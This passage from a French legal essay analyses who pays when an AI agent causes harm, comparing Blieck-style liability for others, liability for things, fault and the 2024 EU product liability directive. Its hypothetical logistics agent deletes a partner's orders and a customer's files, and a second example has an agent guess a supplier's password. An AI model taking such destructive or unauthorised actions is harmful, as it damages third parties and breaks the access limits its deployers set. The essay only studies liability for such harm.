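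The fourth premise is a good argument for new legislation but a weak one for extending Blieck through the courts. The expert group was recommending what the law should be, and the human helpers in its analogy are closer to employees than to the residents of an institution. A judge has to apply a sentence that mentions persons and things separately. French judges read that sentence boldly in 1896 and 1991, but both times they could at least rely on its words.

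### When an agent's conduct is wrongful

The French courts have not settled whether a Blieck supervisor is liable only for wrongful acts. For AI agents, liability would have to be limited to such acts. Parents are liable for any act of their child that directly causes harm, but that rule grew out of cases about injured children. AI agents often cause financial losses, and many losses in business are lawful. When a purchasing agent moves an order from one supplier to another, for example, the first supplier loses money but has no right to compensation.

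Software can meet a definition of fault based only on conduct. Pouget uses the 2017 reform draft, which defines fault as breaking a legal rule or failing in the general duty of prudence or diligence. That definition does not refer to the nature of whoever is at fault. A victim would not have to prove that the agent understood what it was doing, just as with a small child or a mentally ill adult. Pouget also asks whether an AI system could commit an intentional fault, but ordinary compensation does not depend on the answer.

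The standard of care for software is harder to define. Pouget suggests comparing the agent with a reasonable human in the same field, so that a court would judge a self-driving car as a driver and a medical robot as a care provider. He also considers requiring the agent to do better than a human, which would help victims but might discourage innovation. The expert group combined the two approaches by comparing the technology with a human helper until it outperforms humans, and after that with comparable technology that the operator could be expected to use.

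The human standard works well when an agent does something that a person could also have done. A buyer who guesses a supplier's password is at fault, and so is an agent that does the same. But if the agent sends 40,000 price requests in a minute and the supplier's website crashes, a comparison with a human buyer is not useful. The court would have to ask how other AI purchasing agents limit their requests, and it would need to hear technical experts.

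The question is harder still if the agent keeps learning after its release. Pouget cites the Microsoft chatbot that misbehaved on Twitter soon after its launch in 2016. He compares what an agent learns from the public with a person's upbringing and social environment, but is wary of making allowances for upbringing even for humans. If courts made no such allowance for agents, a supervisor could not defend himself by showing that strangers had taught the agent to misbehave. That would be consistent with strict liability, because exposing the agent to the public was part of how he chose to run it.

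### A supervised party that owns nothing

The resident at Sornac could be liable for the fire himself, and the association's liability gave the Blieck family another defendant. An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it. This difference matters little when the supervisor is liable and insured, since few victims recover much from a child or a disabled adult in care.

The lack of a supervisor leaves the victim worse off when an AI agent, rather than a person, causes the harm. In the retirement home case, the victim's family could still recover from the attacker's heirs. The owner of the photographs deleted during the one-hour task could not recover from the agent. If neither the user nor the provider qualifies as supervisor, the owner would need a legal basis other than liability for others.

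The 2017 draft requires that the supervised person's act be one that makes him liable himself. An agent without legal personality could never meet this condition, so a statute for AI agents would need different wording, such as a test of whether a human who did the same thing would be liable.

Guegan would solve the money problem by giving each robot its own compensation fund, sized in proportion to the risk it creates. He cites American rules that required four million dollars to be set aside before a driverless car could go on the road. If claims used up the fund, someone would have to refill it or withdraw the robot from service. This requirement partly answers an objection from Éditions ENI, which warns that an AI system with its own assets could keep causing harm as long as someone financed it.

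The money would still come from those who make and buy the robot. Guegan suggests that the manufacturer pay for the fund and the buyer take out special insurance. He also borrows the idea of "cascade" liability, in which parties are liable in a set order, from the lawyers Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan. The user, the manufacturer and the software developer could share liability for robots in the middle of his scale of autonomy. For the most autonomous robots, he would declare the robot "responsible" and then make the manufacturer pay. Compulsory insurance for whoever is in charge of the robot would give the victim the same money without declaring the robot responsible.

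## The same harm under liability for things, fault and defective products

Compulsory insurance and "cascade" liability would both need new legislation. French law already offers three other ways to claim for harm that an AI agent causes, and none of them requires a court to treat software as a person. A hypothetical case shows how much the Blieck analogy would add to them.

A provider releases an AI agent in January 2027. A logistics firm runs it for eight months to tidy bookings and reschedule deliveries in an online system that several businesses share. One night in September, the agent deletes the orders of a partner company in the same delivery network. The partner loses €80,000 from missed deliveries and rebuilding its order book. The agent also deletes the personal files of a private customer, who spends €3,000 recovering them.

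In this example, neither victim has a contract with the firm or the provider that covers the loss. That assumption is generous for the partner company, because businesses that work together usually have a contract, and its terms, including any cap on damages, would then govern the claim.

### From a tugboat's boiler to custody

The Cour de cassation first applied the part of article 1242(1) on liability for things as a separate rule in the Teffaine case of 1896. A tugboat's boiler had exploded because of a faulty weld and killed a mechanic. The court held the tug's owner liable and ruled that he could not escape liability by blaming the builder or showing that the defect was hidden.

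The Jand'heur ruling of 13 February 1930, which concerned a girl knocked down by a lorry, made this liability strict, so only force majeure or another external cause excuses the custodian. The Franck ruling of 2 December 1941 concerned a doctor whose car was stolen by a thief who then killed a postman with it. The court held that the doctor had lost the use, direction and control of the car and so no longer had custody of it. Those three powers still define custody. Courts presume that the owner holds them until he proves otherwise.

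If the logistics firm had run a lorry into the partner's warehouse, it would have to pay for all the damage, however careful it had been. With an AI agent, the victims have to overcome two obstacles before they can be compensated.

### Whether software is a thing

Many French writers think the article covers only tangible things. The 2017 reform draft and the Senate's 2020 bill would have put that limit into the Code. On this view, the article covers a robot that crushes a crate but not a program that deletes an order, even if the same model runs both.

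The case law is less settled. In 1954 the Lyon Court of Appeal applied the article to electric current. In 1992 a Paris court counted a live television picture as a thing because technical equipment produced it and it could be archived. But in 2014 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to treat an email as a thing in someone's custody. It reasoned that only the email's physical medium could be such a thing, and that a message cannot cause harm by itself because the harm necessarily comes from a human act.

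That reasoning fits an email much better than it fits an AI agent. An email does nothing until someone reads it, but the agent opened the database and deleted the records while nobody at the firm was watching.

Software always runs on some machine, so a court could also avoid the difficulty by treating that machine as the thing. This works for a robot or a self-driving car. In the logistics case, however, the machine is a server in a data centre, and the company that owns it had no control over what the agent did with the orders.

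The victims must also prove that the thing was at least partly the instrument of the harm. Judges presume this when a moving object hits someone. If the object was not moving, the victims must show that its position, condition or functioning was abnormal. This test would suit AI agents rather well. An agent that tidies bookings functions abnormally if it deletes live orders, but a purchasing agent that switches suppliers does not.

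### Whether anyone has custody of it

The other obstacle is autonomy. In 2016 the jurist Alexandra Mendoza-Caminade set out the argument that if programming no longer fixes a machine's actions in advance, the machine escapes human control and nobody can be its custodian.

The three powers look different for the logistics firm. The firm uses the agent for its own business, although the provider may also use the data it collects. The firm decides what the agent works on, but the provider set the rules by which it operates. Control includes the ability to prevent harm, which both companies have to some extent. The provider can train the agent not to delete live records, and the firm can restrict the agent's access or switch it off. The difficulty therefore seems to be that two companies control the agent rather than none.

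French law normally gives custody of a thing to one person at a time. It makes an exception for people who hold the same powers together, such as the co-owners of a robot, but a firm that subscribes to an AI agent and the agent's provider hold different powers. The presumption that the owner has custody may even lead to the wrong company, since the firm does not own the software.

The courts have sometimes required little control. They have accepted that someone who cannot understand his own actions can be a custodian, so it would be odd to excuse a logistics firm because it did not understand how its software reached a decision.

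### Dividing custody between provider and deployer

In a 1946 thesis, Berthold Goldman proposed dividing custody of a thing between a custodian of its structure, who is liable for harm from its internal flaws, and a custodian of its behaviour, who is liable for harm from the way someone uses it. The Cour de cassation adopted the idea on 5 January 1956 in a case about exploding oxygen bottles. It held that an owner who hands over a thing remains liable unless the recipient also gains every means of preventing the harm.

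In its guidance sheet 24 of June 2025, *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA*, the Paris Court of Appeal suggests that, because AI systems are autonomous, this distinction between the two kinds of custody could be used to divide liability between provider and deployer. The sheet names the deployer as a possible custodian but does not discuss whether intangible software counts as a thing.

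In the logistics case, the result would depend on why the agent deleted the orders. If the firm had told it to "clear out old bookings" without defining "old", the cause would lie in the agent's use and the firm would pay. If the model had misread the dates, the cause would lie in its structure and the provider would pay. The victims know only that their data is gone, so they would have to investigate someone else's system to choose the right defendant, which is the kind of work that strict liability should spare them.

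The boundary is also unclear. Lémy Godefroy argues that users do not direct an algorithm that carries out its original programming. If so, most of an agent's behaviour comes from its structure, and the provider would have custody of nearly everything. But a firm that writes an agent's detailed instructions and chooses its tools shapes its behaviour much more than Godefroy allows.

Luc Grynbaum objects to the split in general, arguing that asking who could have prevented the harm brings a subjective inquiry into a liability meant to be objective. The courts have gradually moved away from the split, partly because special rules now cover traffic accidents and defective products. They have also confined it to things with a dangerous force of their own. The split can also leave victims without compensation. In a 2007 case, passengers could sue a flying club only as custodian of the aircraft's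 structure, and they lost because the aircraft had been in perfect condition at take-off.

The victims would do better if the court ignored the split and followed Teffaine. The firm would then pay them in full and could try to recover the money from the provider afterwards.

Another possible model is article 1243 of the Civil Code, which makes an animal's owner or user liable for the harm it causes, even if it has strayed or escaped. Jean-Sébastien Borghetti has proposed a similar rule for AI, under which the custodian is whoever takes the initiative to start the system, even if he later loses control of it. This rule would make the logistics firm liable and largely remove the problem of autonomy. It would give victims nearly everything the Blieck analogy offers without calling the agent a person. The court would still have to accept software as a thing, and article 1243 could not cover AI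 agents without new legislation.

### Fault

A claim based on fault avoids both obstacles, because the court judges what the firm or the provider did. The victim must prove a fault, a loss and a causal link between them, but can claim for any kind of loss, including the partner company's lost business and the customer's files.

The firm might be at fault if it let the agent delete records without human approval, kept no backups, or ignored smaller mistakes in earlier months. According to the Paris guidance sheet, breaching a duty under the AI Act can also be a fault.

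But if the firm did everything that a careful firm would do, the victims recover nothing from it. The firm can argue that there is no point in running an AI agent overnight if an employee has to watch it constantly, just as constant supervision would have defeated the purpose at Sornac.

Causation may be even harder to prove, because the system is opaque and the defendants hold the records. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help with this. Judges could have ordered defendants to disclose evidence, and could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did or failed to do. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. It formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*.

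The withdrawal makes little difference to the two victims here, because they would still have had to prove fault under the proposal. The proposal's disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and a booking agent would probably not be one. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the judge considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

As the Paris guidance sheet points out, French judges also have a partial substitute, which is to infer a fact from serious, precise and consistent clues. For example, if the firm widened the agent's deletion rights on Monday and the orders disappeared on Tuesday night, a judge could infer the causal link without knowing how the model works.

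A defendant might cite a ruling of 19 June 2013 on the search terms that a search engine suggests to its users. The Cour de cassation held that the suggestions came from an automatic process with random results, and so did not express any intention of the company that ran it. But that case was about what the company meant to say, and a company can be careless with access rights without intending anything.

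### Defective products

The last route is the strict liability of manufacturers. The European Parliament and the Council replaced the 1985 rules with *Directive (UE) 2024/2853* (2024), under which software and AI systems expressly count as products. It therefore doesn't matter whether they are tangible, nor does it matter who has custody of them. The manufacturer is liable, and for an AI agent this is normally the provider. If the provider is outside the EU, the victim can claim against others in the supply chain, such as the importer.

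A business that sells an agent under its own brand is liable in the same way as the manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The logistics firm, which only uses the agent, would not be liable unless it had substantially modified the agent outside the provider's control.

The victim must prove a defect, a loss and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Kowalski (2026), in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français*, a report for the Paris Bar, describes the main rules:

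- A judge can order the provider to disclose evidence if the claim is sufficiently substantiated, and must presume a defect if the provider refuses.
- The judge also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm.
- Once the defect is established, the judge presumes causation if the harm is of a kind that usually results from such a defect.
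- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, it is enough to show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The customer would rely on obvious malfunction. A booking agent that deletes family photographs looks like a clear example, but the provider could answer that the agent followed the firm's badly written instructions exactly. The dispute over structure and behaviour would then arise again, this time over whether the product was defective.

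Kowalski explains that under the directive, a manufacturer remains responsible for later defects while it keeps control of the product, for instance because it can still supply updates. If a remote update makes the agent misbehave, the victim can sue the provider directly, which the Blieck analogy does not clearly allow. But the provider can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be a strong defence for AI models, because their behaviour often surprises their developers.

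The directive's rules on loss treat the two victims differently. The directive covers only harm to natural persons, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024). It covers the destruction of data unless the data is used for professional purposes. The deputy Sacha Houlié notes in a written question to the justice minister, *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, that it also excludes purely economic losses. The partner company therefore recovers none of its €80,000. The customer can claim the full €3,000, since the directive abolishes the minimum loss for property claims, which in France was €500.

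People can also suffer losses that the directive does not cover. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A person who loses only money this way could not recover it under the directive.

France could not easily close this gap while transposing the directive, which aims at full harmonisation and leaves national legislatures little room to change its rules. But victims keep any claims under national law that rest on something other than a defect. So a rule that made deployers liable because they run an agent, on the Blieck model or any other, would probably be compatible with the directive.

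### France and the December 2026 deadline

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, which applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. An agent that a firm put to work in April 2026 stays under the old rules. The position is less clear for a model that its provider released before the December date but supplies to new customers in 2027.

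In December 2025 Houlié asked the government when it would bring a text before Parliament and whether it would combine it with the general reform of civil liability. In January 2026 the Ministry of Justice consulted the Paris Bar on a draft that amended only the product liability articles of the Civil Code. Kowalski found the draft broadly faithful to the directive but criticised it for not mentioning medically recognised psychological harm, the makers of software components or the destruction of non-professional data. The destruction of such data is the customer's entire loss in the logistics case.

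France is almost certain to miss the 9 December deadline. On 25 November 2026 the government presented a bill to adapt French law to EU law in several fields, including consumer law (Vie publique, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*). The bill has 52 articles, and Parliament had still not adopted the previous bill of this kind by 3 December, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain*. Even if the new bill covers product liability, it came too late to become law in time.

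Until France transposes the directive, the customer cannot rely on it directly against a private company. A judge would have to interpret the existing articles in line with the directive as far as their wording allows, perhaps by treating the lost files as property. If that failed, the customer might be able to claim compensation from the State for the delay in transposition.

### The Blieck analogy beside the other routes

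The Paris guidance sheet covers fault, things and defective products, but does not mention liability for others. It was written cautiously, since there was no settled case law on AI and revisions were expected. The omission is also understandable because the analogy would make a difference only if the deployer had been careful, the victim was a business or had lost only money, and the court had refused to apply liability for things. The partner company's case could meet all three conditions. But a court that refused because software is intangible would be unlikely to treat the software as a person.

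| Route | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Main defences | Partner company (€80,000) | Private customer (€3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for things | The firm, or the provider if the court splits custody and finds an internal flaw | Software is a thing, the defendant had custody, and abnormal functioning caused the loss | Force majeure; victim's fault | Full loss, if software counts as a thing | Full loss, if software counts as a thing |
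| Fault | Whichever company was careless | Fault, loss and causal link | Force majeure; victim's fault | Full loss, but nothing if both companies were careful | Full loss, but nothing if both companies were careful |
| Defective products | The provider | Defect, loss and causal link, with the help of presumptions | No defect while the provider controlled the product; defect impossible to discover; victim's fault | Nothing | Full loss, once French law covers personal data |
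| Blieck by analogy | The firm, as supervisor | The agent counts as a person, the firm had permanent charge of it, and its wrongful act caused the loss | Force majeure; victim's fault | Full loss, if a court accepts the analogy | Full loss, if a court accepts the analogy |
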